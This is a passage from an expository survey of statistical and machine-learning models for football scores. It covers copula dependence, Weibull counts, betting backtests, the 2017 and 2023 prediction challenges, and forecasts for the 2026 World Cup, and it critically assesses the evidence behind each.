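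The two methods change the probability of a draw in opposite directions. Negative dependence makes it more likely that one team scores many goals and the other few, so it moves probability from 0–0 and 2–2 to 2–0 and 0–2. Maher, Dixon and Coles, and Karlis and Ntzoufras all introduced dependence partly because their data contained more draws than independent scores would produce, and a copula with a negative κ would have predicted even fewer.

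### McHale and Scarf

Ian McHale and Phil Scarf used copulas in 2007 to model shots in the Premier League. They found that a team's shots and its opponent's were negatively dependent, presumably because a team that keeps the ball stops the other side from shooting. They also included passes and tackles, and concluded that more passes and crosses went with more shots.

McHale and Scarf then turned to goals in *Modelling the dependence of goals scored by opposing teams in international soccer* (2011), fitting copula models to matches between national teams. Dependence was low when the teams were closely matched and became increasingly negative as the mismatch grew. A single dependence parameter κ for all matches would miss this pattern.

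Part of any negative correlation in pooled scores comes from mismatches in the teams' strengths. *On the dependency of soccer scores*, a paper on the 2016 European Championship, points out that a model can produce negative dependence just by including information about both teams, even if their goals are otherwise independent. McHale and Scarf allowed for match information in the expected goals, so this effect alone does not explain their result, but any difference in strength that their model missed would still push the estimate down.

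In *Football scores, the Poisson distribution and 30 years of final year projects*, Scarf later described the negative dependence in this work as only slight and called football scores "almost independent".

### The 2017 Premier League model

Boshnakov and colleagues modelled each team's goals with a Weibull count distribution and joined the two distributions with a Frank copula. They kept Maher's attack strengths, defence strengths and home advantage, but used them to set the Weibull rate parameter r instead of the expected number of goals. They also tried a Gaussian copula, but the Frank copula tended to fit better.

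Their data covered ten Premier League seasons, from 2006/07 to 2015/16. They fitted the model to the previous four and a half seasons (1,710 matches), forecast the next week's matches, then moved the window forward and refitted the model. They forecast only the second half of each season, when promoted clubs had played enough matches to be rated. This produced 1,140 forecasts from six half-seasons.

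Boshnakov and his colleagues gave older matches less weight, as in the Dixon–Coles model, but chose the decay rate ξ by how well the model forecast both match results and over/under 2.5 goals. They settled on 0.002 per half-week, a half-life of 3.3 years compared with one year for Dixon and Coles. The choice was not very firm, because the total they maximised changed by only about one unit over the range they plotted. That total was about −316, which is what roughly 190 matches would produce.

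At the end of 2015/16 the estimates were:

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Home shape, c | 1.050 | 0.042 |
| Away shape, c | 0.983 | 0.048 |
| Copula parameter, κ | −0.456 | 0.196 |

Both shapes are within about 1.2 standard errors of 1, so neither estimate alone rules out Poisson goals. The dependence is clearer, at 2.3 standard errors from zero, but it is weak, with a Kendall's τ of −0.05 on a scale where 0 is no association and −1 is perfect disagreement in rank. Ratings were much less certain for clubs with few matches in the window. For example, the standard error of Blackburn's attack strength was 0.316, four times Arsenal's.

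They compared the model with three simpler versions to see which ingredient helped:

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 61 | −3264.0 | 6650.0 |
| Independent Weibull | 63 | −3259.0 | 6644.0 |
| Poisson with copula | 62 | −3257.1 | 6638.2 |
| Weibull with copula | 64 | −3250.0 | 6628.0 |

The full model has the best AIC, and the copula improves the fit more than the Weibull shape parameters do. But these gains are hard to reconcile with the estimates above. Estimating a parameter instead of fixing it usually raises the log-likelihood by about half the square of the distance between the estimate and the fixed value, measured in standard errors. The two shapes should therefore add less than 1 and κ about 2.7, but in the table they add 7.1 and 9.0. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, so the case for modelling goals with Weibull counts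 is weaker than the AIC figures suggest.

A separate test in the paper looks more favourable to the Weibull count distribution. It used the pooled goals of all away teams between 2010/11 and 2014/15. The test rejected the Poisson distribution, with a chi-squared statistic of 23.5 against a 5% critical value of 11.1, but did not reject the Weibull count distribution, with 6.6 against 9.5. The estimated shape parameter for away goals was 0.85. Kharrat and Boshnakov (2019), in *Football data analysis*, made a similar comparison on Premier League away goals and again rejected the Poisson distribution.

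Neither of these tests included team strengths, so they have the same flaw as Reep's, and a Weibull shape below 1 may only reflect the pooling of strong and weak teams. Adrian and colleagues had raised the same problem in data on the number of children born to a sample of women, and ended their paper by asking "Is it heterogeneity or is it just Weibull?" For away goals in the Premier League, it seems to have been mostly heterogeneity, since the shape rose from 0.85 to 0.98 once Boshnakov and colleagues gave each team its own strengths.

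### Calibration and betting

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. To check this, Boshnakov and his colleagues sorted the forecasts of each result by probability and divided them in half. They halved each group again, then kept splitting only the groups at the two ends, which showed extreme forecasts in more detail. For each group they plotted how often the result occurred against the average forecast. The points for home wins, draws and away wins lay near the diagonal, where the points for a perfectly calibrated model would lie.

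This calibration is reassuring, but it is a weak test, because a forecaster who knew nothing about the teams and gave every match the league's long-run percentages would also be calibrated. The paper shows calibration curves only for the full model and gives no log loss or RPS for any of the four models, so its evidence that the full model forecasts better than the others comes from betting results.

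They bet at the average odds, with average overrounds of 5.5% for match results and 6.0% for over/under 2.5 goals. A bet qualified if its expected profit was above 3.8%, and the stake was the Kelly fraction of one unit, with the bankroll reset to one unit after every bet. The earlier example of a home win at odds of 1.90, with an expected profit of 4.5%, would just qualify. They chose the 3.8% threshold on 120 matches from weeks 20 and 21 of each season and bet on the other 1,020:

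| Model | Result bets | Return on stakes | Over/under bets | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 675 | 11.9% | 377 | 8.8% |
| Independent Weibull | 663 | 13.2% | 385 | 8.9% |
| Poisson with copula | 632 | 12.1% | 366 | 9.0% |
| Weibull with copula | 612 | 21.2% | 356 | 15.5% |

With a stake of one unit on every bet, the full model returned 23.4% on match results, so the profit did not depend on the Kelly rule. A bootstrap with 100 resamples gave a 95% interval for the final profit entirely above zero.

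These are the best returns of any large test described so far, but the six half-seasons may simply have been lucky for models of this kind. The independent Poisson model also made 12%, although bookmakers had known about such models for decades. Langseth's similar model with fixed strengths made a large profit in one of the same half-seasons and a larger loss in the next. The standard error of the return on the 612 equal-stake bets would be roughly 5 to 6 percentage points.

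It is also odd that adding only the copula or only the Weibull shapes changed the return on match results by about one percentage point or less, while adding both raised it by nine. In the running example, the fitted shapes barely change any probability that a bettor would use. They may matter only in combination with the copula, but a few lucky results among the bets on which the models disagreed would produce the same pattern. The Kelly stakes totalled only 65.8 units, and the full model's advantage over the Poisson model with a copula was 6.9 units.

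The threshold came from matches in all six seasons, so a bettor in the first season could not have known it. The comparison did not include the Dixon–Coles or bivariate Poisson models, so it doesn't establish whether the Frank copula handles dependence better than either of them.

Boshnakov and colleagues proposed that bookmakers supply their own estimates of the expected total goals and the gap between the teams, then use the Weibull model to price the other markets consistently. They did not suggest leaving all pricing to the model, noting that a bettor using it can choose which matches to bet on, while a bookmaker has to price every match.

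### Does the clock restart after a goal?

A process with independent waiting times from one distribution is called a renewal process, because it starts afresh after each event. Kharrat, Boshnakov and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible Regression Models for Count Data Based on Renewal Processes*, distinguish it from a process in which the chance of an event depends on how many have already happened. In the Weibull model, the only part of a match's history that affects a team's chance of scoring is the time since its own last goal.

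Kharrat and Boshnakov dropped the Poisson distribution on the grounds that goals are more likely towards the end of each half, possibly because players tire. But if the scoring rate rises in a way that is fixed before kick-off, each team's total is still Poisson, so late goals don't justify using Weibull counts. A scoring rate that changes with the time since the last goal would justify them.

Tired defenders can't explain the fitted shapes. With c = 1.05, a home team averaging 1.6 goals has a 1.5% chance per minute of scoring one minute after its last goal, and a 1.9% chance after 45 minutes without one. The chance drops again after each goal, even one in the 80th minute, when the defenders are still tired. The away shape, just below 1, implies that visitors become slightly less likely to score the longer they go without a goal, whereas tired defenders would make them more likely to score.

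The model also does not account for the current score. An away goal does not change the home team's scoring rate, although Dixon and Robinson had found that scoring rates depend strongly on who is ahead. The copula adds dependence between the full-time totals, but it cannot represent a team that attacks harder after conceding.

The fit gives little direct evidence about waiting times, because it uses only final scores. Anything that makes the goal totals more or less variable than Poisson will move c away from 1, including injuries and changes in form that the ratings miss. Times to the first goal could help choose the waiting-time distribution, as Kharrat and his colleagues suggest for renewal models in general, but they can't show whether the process restarts after a goal.

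A forecaster can ignore all this and treat the Weibull model as a count distribution with an adjustable variance, which Kharrat and colleagues describe as perhaps the simplest way to use such models. It is then worth using only if it forecasts better than the Poisson, and with c so close to 1, the two models are too similar for it to improve the forecasts much.

### Copulas with more information about the teams

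Later work kept the copula but returned to Poisson distributions for goals, and replaced the attack and defence strengths with published information about the teams. Van der Wurp, Groll and colleagues (2020) modelled the 320 matches of the men's World Cups from 2002 to 2018 in *Generalised joint regression for count data*. Their 18 variables included each team's FIFA ranking, average age and odds of winning the tournament.

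Separate equations for the two teams let the FIFA ranking have different effects for the first-named and second-named teams, which makes no sense at a World Cup. Van der Wurp and his colleagues subtracted from the log-likelihood a penalty that grew with the difference between the two effects, and set it so high that the effects became practically equal. This is a form of regularisation, which restricts a model's parameters to stop it from fitting noise. When they left out each tournament in turn and forecast it from the other four, the penalised models did substantially better.

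The choice of copula mattered far less. They ranked 19 versions on five measures, and the Frank copula tied for first, but it improved on independence only slightly or not at all. The Plackett copula had the best AIC but came 17th on the forecasts. The estimated dependence was positive, with a Kendall's τ of 0.10, whereas the Premier League study had found −0.05. The sign may have changed because the competitions and the information about the teams were different, or because such a weak effect is hard to measure.

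These estimates are also limited in what they mean, because count data determine the copula only at the cumulative probabilities that whole numbers of goals can produce. Two copulas can match at all those points, differ in between, and still give identical score matrices.

van der Wurp and Groll, in *Using (Copula) Regression and Machine Learning to Model and Predict Football Results*, repeated the exercise on seven European leagues, with about 11,000 forecasts from 2015/16 until the pandemic. They used bookmakers' odds, Elo ratings, squad values and recent goals as inputs. They also tried the lasso, a penalty that shrinks weak effects to exactly zero. The simplest Poisson model had an RPS of 0.1938, and the best copula models, which used both penalties, had 0.1935.

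All the models lost money. The copulas without penalties lost the least, about 2.5% when they used information about both teams, compared with 4.3% for the equivalent Poisson model. With some 9,000 bets each, that difference could be due to chance. The copulas with both penalties had the best RPS but lost 8% to 10%. In the two examples of these models that van der Wurp and Groll examined in detail, the copula parameter was practically zero, so the forecasts were those of two independent Poisson distributions.

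## 2017 to 2026: machine learning and tournament forecasts

Linking the two teams' goals had improved forecasts very little, so any large improvement had to come from better estimates of the scoring rates, λ and μ. Much of the machine-learning work on football scores therefore has two steps. An algorithm estimates the rates from many kinds of information about the teams, and then a formula, often Maher's independent Poisson model, turns them into a score matrix.

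### What goes in

Ratings are the simplest input. Elo ratings, which come from chess, change more after a surprising result than after an expected one. The version for national teams in Rezaei and Samadi (2026), *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, is

$$R' = R + \kappa\,\Gamma\,(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R - R_{\text{opp}})/400}}$$

at a neutral venue. S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, and E is its expected value. The weight κ runs from 20 for a friendly to 60 for a World Cup match, and Γ rises from 1 to 1.5 for a two-goal win and 1.75 for a three-goal win. If Spain (2,123) draw with Morocco (1,923) at a World Cup, E is 0.76 and Spain lose 15.6 points.

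A regression converts ratings into goals. Winkelmann and colleagues fitted one to the 2023/24 season in England, Germany, Italy and Spain, where d is the home team's Elo lead:

$$\ln\lambda = 0.445 + 0.0019\,d, \qquad \ln\mu = 0.225 - 0.0019\,d$$

For two teams with equal ratings, the formula gives scoring rates of 1.56 for the home team and 1.25 for the away team. If the home team's rating is 200 points higher, the rates become 2.28 and 0.86. The formula needs very little data, but it gives the same forecast for a team that wins 4–3 every week as for one that wins 1–0.

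*The Open International Soccer Database for machine learning* (Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues, 2018) describes pi-ratings as two numbers per team, its expected goal differences at home and away against an average opponent.

Expected goals measure the quality of a team's shots instead of counting the goals it scored. Each shot is given the probability that a shot from that position, in those circumstances, goes in, and the team's total for the match is the sum of these probabilities. Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2024), in *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*, put shots at 20 to 30 per match, of which 10% to 15% become goals. There are therefore roughly eight times as many shots as goals, so a short run of matches is less misleading when judged by expected goals. But shot data are missing for many smaller leagues.

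Market values and player ratings reflect squad changes before the new squad has played a match. Bookmakers' odds are probably the most informative single input, but a model that uses them is no longer an independent check on those odds.

### How trees produce λ and μ

A regression tree sorts past performances by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a team's Elo lead was above 100 and whether its squad was worth twice its opponent's. Its forecast for a team in a new match is the average number of goals in the group that team falls into. A single tree is unreliable because changing a few matches in the data can change its questions. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random sample of the matches, with a random subset of the inputs available for each question. If three trees gave 1.4, 1.9 and 1.5 goals, their average would be λ = 1.6. The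 same process applied to the opponent gives μ.

Boosting fits trees one after another. With Poisson goals, it fits each new tree to x − λ, the goals scored minus the goals predicted by the earlier trees, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to ln λ. Koopman and Lit's score-driven updates also use x − λ, but to adjust a team's rating rather than the formula for λ.

Trees find thresholds and combinations of inputs that nobody specified, but they need data from many matches. A forest also can't predict more goals than the highest average in any of its groups of training matches, so it may underrate the favourite in an unusually one-sided match.

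### The 2017 and 2023 challenges

Two public competitions tested these methods on matches that had not yet been played. For the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, Dubitzky and his colleagues released 216,743 results from 52 leagues in 35 countries, giving only the date, season, league, teams and score for each match. They left out richer data because forecasters have less than a week to update a model between rounds, and for most leagues only scores are available in time. Entrants could use no other data, and had to give probabilities for 206 matches from 31 March 2017 onwards.

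*Learning to predict soccer results from relational data with gradient boosted trees* (Hubáček, Šourek and Železný, 2019) describes the winning entry, which applied boosted trees to pi-ratings and a version of PageRank. PageRank is Google's method for ranking web pages, and here it rates a team highly if it does well against other highly rated teams. The organisers' own model, which did slightly better, used k-nearest neighbours, a method that finds the past matches most similar to the upcoming one and counts how they ended.

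| Entry | RPS | Correct results out of 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 0.2054 | 107 |
| Hubáček and colleagues | 0.2063 | 108 |
| Constantinou | 0.2083 | 106 |
| *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* | 0.2087 | 111 |

The fourth-placed team picked the most winners. Its paper, *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018), compares models that predict results directly with a hierarchical Poisson model of goals, and finds that the two approaches forecast about equally well. Goddard found much the same in English football in 2005.

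The ranking could easily have been different. Suppose that, in a typical match, one entry gives the home win five percentage points more than another entry does and the away win five points less, or the reverse. Over 206 matches, the standard error of the difference in their RPS is about 0.003, and first and fourth place were only 0.0033 apart.

The 2023 Challenge was larger. Berrar and his colleagues supplied 302,691 past matches, allowed any other public data, and asked for forecasts of 736 matches in the second half of April, which rescheduling cut to 714. One task again asked for the probabilities of the three results. The other asked for exact scores, in whole numbers, and judged them by the root-mean-square error:

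$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2\right]}$$

The most likely score doesn't always have the lowest expected squared error. In the running example, the most likely score is 1–1, but 2–1, which comes from rounding λ = 1.6 and μ = 1.1 to whole numbers, has a lower expected squared error (2.87 against 3.07). A forecaster needs only good scoring rates for this task, not a score matrix. Neither task tested how well a model spread probability over the individual scores.

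The organisers again entered out of competition, and their nearest-neighbour and neural-network models were among the best. They concluded that simple algorithms perform well compared with complex ones, and that knowledge of football matters most when it is built into the inputs. Yeung et al. (2024), in *Evaluating Soccer Match Prediction Models*, tried deep learning and boosted trees on pi-ratings. Their entry came 16th with an RPS of 0.2195. This score can't be compared with those from 2017, because an RPS depends heavily on how predictable the matches were.

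### Hybrid forecasts for national teams

National teams play few matches and even fewer serious ones, so there is little data to train a model on. Andreas Groll, Christophe Ley and colleagues dealt with this by first estimating team ratings, then using them as an input to a random forest. *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018* (2018) compares Poisson regression, random forests and team ratings on the World Cups from 2002 to 2014, predicting each tournament from the other three. Ratings and forests did best of the three methods, and combining them did better still. The test was small, with 256 matches, and it used later tournaments to predict earlier ones, which no one could have done at the time.

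Achim Zeileis and the group's other current members have since added more inputs. Zeileis (2026), in *Football meets machine learning*, lists four main ones for the 2026 World Cup:

- Match abilities come from an independent Poisson model of eight years of internationals, with more weight on recent matches, much as Dixon and Coles had done.
- Bookmaker abilities come from the title odds of 24 firms. The group removes the overround and averages the odds, then searches for the team strengths that would reproduce them in a simulated tournament. This separates a team's strength from an easy draw.
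- Player ratings compare the goal difference while a player is on the pitch with what the other players involved would lead one to expect.
- Market values come from Transfermarkt, a website whose users estimate what each player would cost.

The forest also uses weaker inputs such as the FIFA ranking, the number of Champions League players and GDP per head. The group trained it on the men's World Cups and European Championships from 2006 to 2024, about 535 matches. That is very little data for a forest with so many inputs, but the match abilities already summarise thousands of other games. For each possible pairing, the forest predicts each team's average goals from the differences between the teams, and two independent Poisson distributions with those averages give the probability of each score.

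### Simulating a tournament

The University of Innsbruck, where Zeileis works, describes the simulation as going game by game under FIFA's rules. One run works like this:

1. Draw a score for every group match from its score matrix, and award the points.
2. Rank each group. Rezaei and Samadi separate teams that are level on points by the results between them, then by overall goal difference, goals scored, fair play and FIFA ranking.
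3. Take the top two from each of the 12 groups and the eight best third-placed teams. There are 495 possible sets of groups that supply those eight, and FIFA's table gives the pairings for each.
4. Play the knockout rounds, with a rule for draws, until one team remains.

A team's title chance is the share of simulated tournaments it wins. The simulation has to model scores as well as results, because goals may decide the ranking of teams level on points.

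In the last step, the method for settling drawn knockout ties affects a team's forecast chance of winning the tournament. Rezaei and Samadi settle a draw after 90 minutes with a coin toss. If the running example is a knockout tie at a neutral ground, this sends the stronger team through 61.4% of the time. Zeileis's group simulates extra time first and tosses the coin only for penalties. With a third of the normal scoring rates in extra time, the stronger team goes through 62.8% of the time. The champion now has to win five knockout ties, and the team's chance of winning five like this one is 8.7% with the first method and 9.8% with the second.

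An error in a team's strength grows in the same way. Luck differs from match to match, but the model makes the same mistake about the team in every round. Suppose it misjudges the team's scoring rate by 10% and its opponents' rates by 10% in the other direction:

| Model's view of the team | Scoring rates | Wins one tie | Wins five ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 1.44 and 1.21 | 55.3% | 5.2% |
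| Correct | 1.60 and 1.10 | 61.4% | 8.7% |
| Too high | 1.76 and 0.99 | 67.2% | 13.7% |

An error of about six percentage points in one match makes a team's title chance more than 1.5 times what it should be.

Running more simulations reduces the random error from simulation but doesn't correct errors in the model. With 100,000 runs, the standard error of a 14.5% title chance is already only 0.1 percentage points. Sarthak Mondal at the University of Portsmouth ran a million simulations of the 2026 World Cup and made England favourites, with a 15.9% chance of winning. Rezaei and Samadi, with 5,000 runs, gave England about 5%.

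### Fifteen points in the Champions League

The same method can estimate how many points a club will need. Since 2024/25, the Champions League has begun with 36 clubs in one table, each playing eight matches. The top eight go straight to the last 16, and the next 16 enter a play-off. Before the first season in this format, the data company Opta gave a club with 15 points a 73% chance of finishing in the top eight, but every club that got 15 points finished outside it.

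Winkelmann and colleagues' study of the new format, first posted in August 2025 and revised a year later, attributes much of the higher threshold to a shortage of draws. A draw gives the two teams two points in total and a win gives three, so fewer draws raise both the number of points in the table and the threshold. Their independent Poisson model, fitted to the national leagues, predicted 31 draws in 144 matches. There were 18, and only 46 of 10,000 simulations had so few. The model gave 15 points a 39% chance.

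They then fitted the Dixon–Coles correction to the 2024/25 Champions League itself and estimated ρ at +0.102, with a standard error of 0.096. A positive ρ, opposite in sign to Dixon and Coles's estimate, makes 0–0 and 1–1 less likely. The expected number of draws fell to 26, and the chance with 15 points fell to 22%. These figures describe a finished season and are not forecasts.

In the next season, which was a proper test, the model predicted 26 draws and there were 25. Its log loss over the 144 matches was 0.8966, only a tiny improvement on the 0.8988 for independent Poisson. The bivariate Poisson model, whose shared component can only make draws more common, had a log loss of 0.9074. With both seasons in the data, ρ shrank to 0.036.

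Opta's figure looks more reasonable in light of the paper's more general simulations, which draw new clubs and fixtures each time. In these, 15 points is enough about 70% of the time with ρ = 0 and 58% with ρ = 0.2, so much of the difference between 73% and 22% came from the clubs and results of one season. In the same simulations, a club with 11 points reached at least the play-offs 99.96% of the time, yet Dinamo Zagreb went out with 11 in the first year. That could be very bad luck, but the model also fixes each club's Elo rating in September and treats it as exact, which makes its forecasts too confident.

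### A backtest that looks too good

Rezaei and Samadi's idea was that a team's recent path matters as well as its current rating. For each match, they took the difference between the teams' Elo ratings in six successive months, and reduced the six numbers to one or two weighted sums that best separate wins, draws and defeats. They did this in two ways, called SIR and SAVE, one using the averages of the three groups and the other their spread. The sums then replaced the current Elo difference in a Poisson regression for each team's goals. They tested 11 models on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, fitting each one only to matches from before the tournament:

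| Model | RPS, 2018 | RPS, 2022 | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on current Elo | 0.218 | 0.220 | 51% |
| Poisson, current Elo | 0.210 | 0.215 | 52% |
| Boosted trees | 0.213 | 0.217 | 53% |
| Average of four models | 0.210 | 0.209 | 55% |
| Poisson, Elo history (SIR) | 0.121 | 0.133 | 69% |
| Poisson, Elo history (SAVE) | 0.123 | 0.131 | 68% |

The models without the ratings history scored about as close together as expected, and the boosted trees did no better than the Poisson regression. Adding six months of ratings improved the RPS by about 0.085, which is far too much to believe when only 0.0033 separated first from fourth in the 2017 Challenge.

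The model's forecasts for 2026 are inconsistent with the backtest RPS of 0.127. If its SIR probabilities for the 72 group matches were exactly right, their expected average RPS would be 0.191, and picking the favourite would be correct in 56% of matches.

The most likely explanation is that results leaked into the inputs. The paper states that every input predates the match, but its formula for the Elo history begins with the rating for the month of the match. If that is a month-end rating, it already includes the result. A narrow World Cup win over an equal opponent widens the gap between the two teams by 60 points. A model comparing that month's ratings with the previous month's would easily detect the change.

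The tournament tables are also inconsistent. They rank the United States last in its group, with 1.6 expected points, but give it at least a 66% chance of reaching the last 32.

### Spain win the World Cup

On 19 July 2026 Spain beat Argentina in the final after extra time, as FIFA (2026) reported. England finished third and France fourth. These were the title chances beforehand, in percent:

| Forecast | Spain | Argentina | England | France |
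|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeileis | 14.5 | under 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| University of Portsmouth | 10.1 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 10.2 |
| Rezaei and Samadi, SIR | 16.5 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |

Zeileis's group correctly forecast the winner, and its top three teams all reached the semi-finals. The forecast differed from the bookmakers' mainly in ranking Germany fourth, when many bookmakers had Germany seventh, and in ranking Brazil and Argentina lower. Argentina reached the final and Germany missed the semi-finals, so the bookmakers were more accurate on those two teams.

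Rezaei and Samadi's model, which had the suspicious backtest, produced the most impressive-looking forecast. Its illustrative bracket had Spain beating Argentina in the final, with a probability of 50.7%. The University of Liverpool's *Is it Euro 2024 all over again* (2026) reports another model, built on individual players, that also had Spain as favourites but predicted a final against England.

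One champion is very weak evidence of which model is better. Spain had a 14.5% chance of the title in Zeileis's forecast and 10.1% in the Portsmouth one, so its win favours Zeileis's by 1.4 to 1. If the two were thought equally likely to be the better forecast beforehand, the probability that Zeileis's is better rises from 50% to 59%. If Argentina had scored the decisive goal in extra time instead, the ratings and scoring rates behind every forecast would have been no better or worse.

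A favourite with a 14.5% chance fails to win about six times in seven, so even a good model's favourite will usually not win. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the group made Brazil favourites for the 2022 World Cup with about 15% and France favourites for Euro 2024 with 19.2%, and neither won. Zeileis (2026) also reports that the group correctly picked the United States to win the 2019 Women's World Cup but picked the wrong team in 2023.

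Long winning streaks are misleading because so many people make predictions. A forecaster with a 15% chance of naming each champion has about a 1 in 300 chance of naming three in a row, so among hundreds of forecasters somebody probably will. The economist Joachim Klement correctly predicted the World Cup winners in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Jaramillo Palacio (2026) reported on 1 July, in *El modelo matemático que acertó tres campeones del mundo falla*, that several of Klement's projections for 2026 had already proved wrong.

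Scoring every match uses far more of the evidence. A pre-tournament forecast can be scored this way if it covers every possible pairing, as Zeileis's does. Dubitzky and colleagues describe a Euro 2016 competition that used this method. Entrants gave probabilities for each team against all 23 others, and the organisers scored the pairings that took place. The organisers also asked for each team's chance of reaching each stage, which tests much more of a simulation than asking only for the winner.

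Scoring a forecast on each match also counts surprises that a correct pick for champion can hide. BBC Science Focus' *Here's who'll win the World Cup, according to science* (2026) notes that Spain opened with a goalless draw against Cape Verde. Rezaei and Samadi had given a draw a probability of 10.1% with one method and 8.7% with the other, for log losses of 2.29 and 2.44 respectively. One such result is not a serious failure, but too many over a tournament would show that the model overrates favourites.

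Even the 104 matches of a World Cup are few for comparing models. If two models' forecasts differ by five percentage points in a typical match, as in the earlier calculation, the standard error of the difference in RPS over the tournament is about 0.004. Detecting a gap like the one between first and fourth in 2017 would take around 640 matches, which is about six World Cups or less than two Premier League seasons. The same limit applies to language models' forecasts of the tournament.

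## 2019 to 2026: how much the score distribution matters

The machine-learning systems improved the scoring rates and mostly kept a simple formula for the score matrix. Keeping the rates fixed and changing only the formula shows how much a refinement such as the Dixon–Coles correction contributes by itself. Few studies have done this, because each model usually estimates its own team strengths.

### Comparing complete models

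*Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde, 2017) compared ten models of four kinds. Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry models turn the gap between two teams' strengths directly into probabilities for the result. The other two kinds were independent and bivariate Poisson models of the goals. All ten models gave more weight to recent and important matches, and the test covered domestic leagues and national teams. The two kinds of Poisson model had the best RPS.

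Hubáček (2024), in *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization*, describes a wider test, first published in 2021 as *Forty years of score-based soccer match outcome prediction*. It compared new implementations of nine existing models on the largest public set of results. Four were statistical models that used Poisson or Weibull distributions for goals, with and without dependence between the two teams' scores. The other five were rating systems, including Elo and pi-ratings. The accuracy of all nine was "remarkably similar", mainly because they gave similar probabilities for the same matches. The result for the Weibull model with dependence is disappointing, because it had earned far more than its simpler versions in the 2017 betting test.

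Hubáček built a classifier from many features of past scores that beat the existing models by a clear margin but did much worse than the bookmakers.

### Goals that depend on the opponent's goals

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to replace τ, the Dixon–Coles factor that changes only four scores. Petretta and colleagues proposed the Mar-Co model, named after its marginal and conditional distributions. The home team's goals follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The away team's goals follow one whose mean depends on h, the number the home team scored:

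$$Y \mid X = h \;\sim\; \text{Poisson}\left(\exp\left[\theta_1 + \theta_2\ln\mu + \theta_3\ln\frac{F_\mu(h)}{1-F_\mu(h)}\right]\right)$$

Here F_μ(h) is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean μ is at most h. The two teams' goals are independent if θ1 = 0, θ2 = 1 and θ3 = 0. A mirror-image version makes the home team's goals depend on the away team's, and the model averages the two versions.

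The estimate of θ3 for the Bundesliga was −0.078. In the running example, with the other two parameters at their neutral values, this gives the away team a scoring rate of 1.16 if the home team fails to score, 1.03 if it scores once and 0.93 if it scores twice. A positive θ3 would make the away team's rate rise with the home team's goals, producing tighter matches. The Bundesliga was the only one of the five big leagues whose 95% interval lay clearly away from zero. The other estimates ranged from −0.027 in France to 0.015 in Spain.

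Petretta and colleagues compared Mar-Co's forecasts with those of the Dixon–Coles model from 2016/17 until the pandemic. To test whether the difference in accuracy could be luck, they randomly swapped the two models' accuracy scores match by match and recalculated the difference 10,000 times. Mar-Co was ahead for match results, but 14% of the shuffles gave it a bigger lead than it actually had. Dixon–Coles was ahead for over/under 1.5 goals, but chance could easily produce a lead of that size. Mar-Co was ahead for over/under 2.5, where ρ has no effect, and only about 2% of the shuffles gave it a bigger lead.

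One of the three bets gave a result at the 2% level, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The parameters θ1 and θ2 also change the number of goals the model expects, so part of the gain may come from better predictions of total goals rather than a better model of the dependence between the teams' scores. Judging by the scale of the paper's charts, the gaps were all tiny, below 0.0006 RPS per match.

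Nolan, Barreto-Souza and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence*, use a simpler version of the same idea:

$$X \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda), \qquad Y \mid X = x \;\sim\; \text{Poisson}\left(\mu\, e^{\varphi x - \lambda(e^{\varphi}-1)}\right)$$

The last term in the exponent keeps the away team's average at μ. Fitting the model to 1,140 Premier League matches from three seasons gave an estimate for φ of −0.107, with a 95% interval from −0.147 to −0.066. Each home goal therefore multiplies the away team's scoring rate by 0.90. In the running example, the correlation between the teams' goals would be −0.13, and the probability of a draw would fall from 24.9% to 23.0%.

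In cross-validation, the expected log-probability of unseen scores rose by 13 in total, or 0.011 per match, more than 20 times the gain that Foulds's test implied for ρ. But the model doesn't include team strengths, a limitation that Nolan and colleagues acknowledge. Its scoring rates depend only on attendance and fouls, so φ reflects mismatches between strong and weak teams as well as any real effect of one team's goals on the other's.

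Petretta and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.085 between the two teams' goals across the five leagues. Differences in team strength alone can produce a correlation of roughly this size. In the Bundesliga, these differences contributed about 0.44 to the variance of the goal difference. If a stronger team scores more and concedes less in equal measure, the covariance between the two teams' scoring rates is −0.11. The correlation between their goals in the pooled matches is then about −0.08, even if the goals are independent within each match.

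Nolan and colleagues also tried reversing the model so that away goals influenced home goals. The two versions predicted complete scores equally well, but the researchers preferred the original because it predicted away goals better than the reversed version predicted home goals. That comparison is unfair because home teams scored more, and larger counts are harder to predict.

### Women's football

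The same problem affects the most striking case of negative dependence. Michels and colleagues studied nine seasons of the top women's leagues in England, Germany, France and Spain. Goalless draws occurred 44% to 74% as often as would be expected if the two teams' goals were independent, while 3–0 and 4–0 wins were mostly more common than expected. The correlations between the teams' goals ranged from −0.26 to −0.40. With the estimated scoring rates, the Dixon–Coles correction could not produce a correlation below −0.05.

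They therefore used other members of the Sarmanov family, which share the form

$$P(x, y) = P_1(x)\,P_2(y)\,\big[1 + \omega\, q_1(x)\, q_2(y)\big]$$

P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of the two teams' goals, and each q must average zero, as it does in the Dixon–Coles correction. Setting q(x) to e^(−x) minus its average changes the probability of every score. With ω = −0.5 in the running example, this choice multiplies the probability of 0–0 by 0.84 and that of 3–0 by 1.08. P₁ and P₂ can be negative binomial instead of Poisson.

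Michels and colleagues fitted these models with and without team strengths. The table shows how much each addition lowered the AIC, so a higher figure means a bigger improvement:

| Addition to independent Poisson | England | Germany | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team strengths | 497 | 1,525 | 2,354 | 1,903 |
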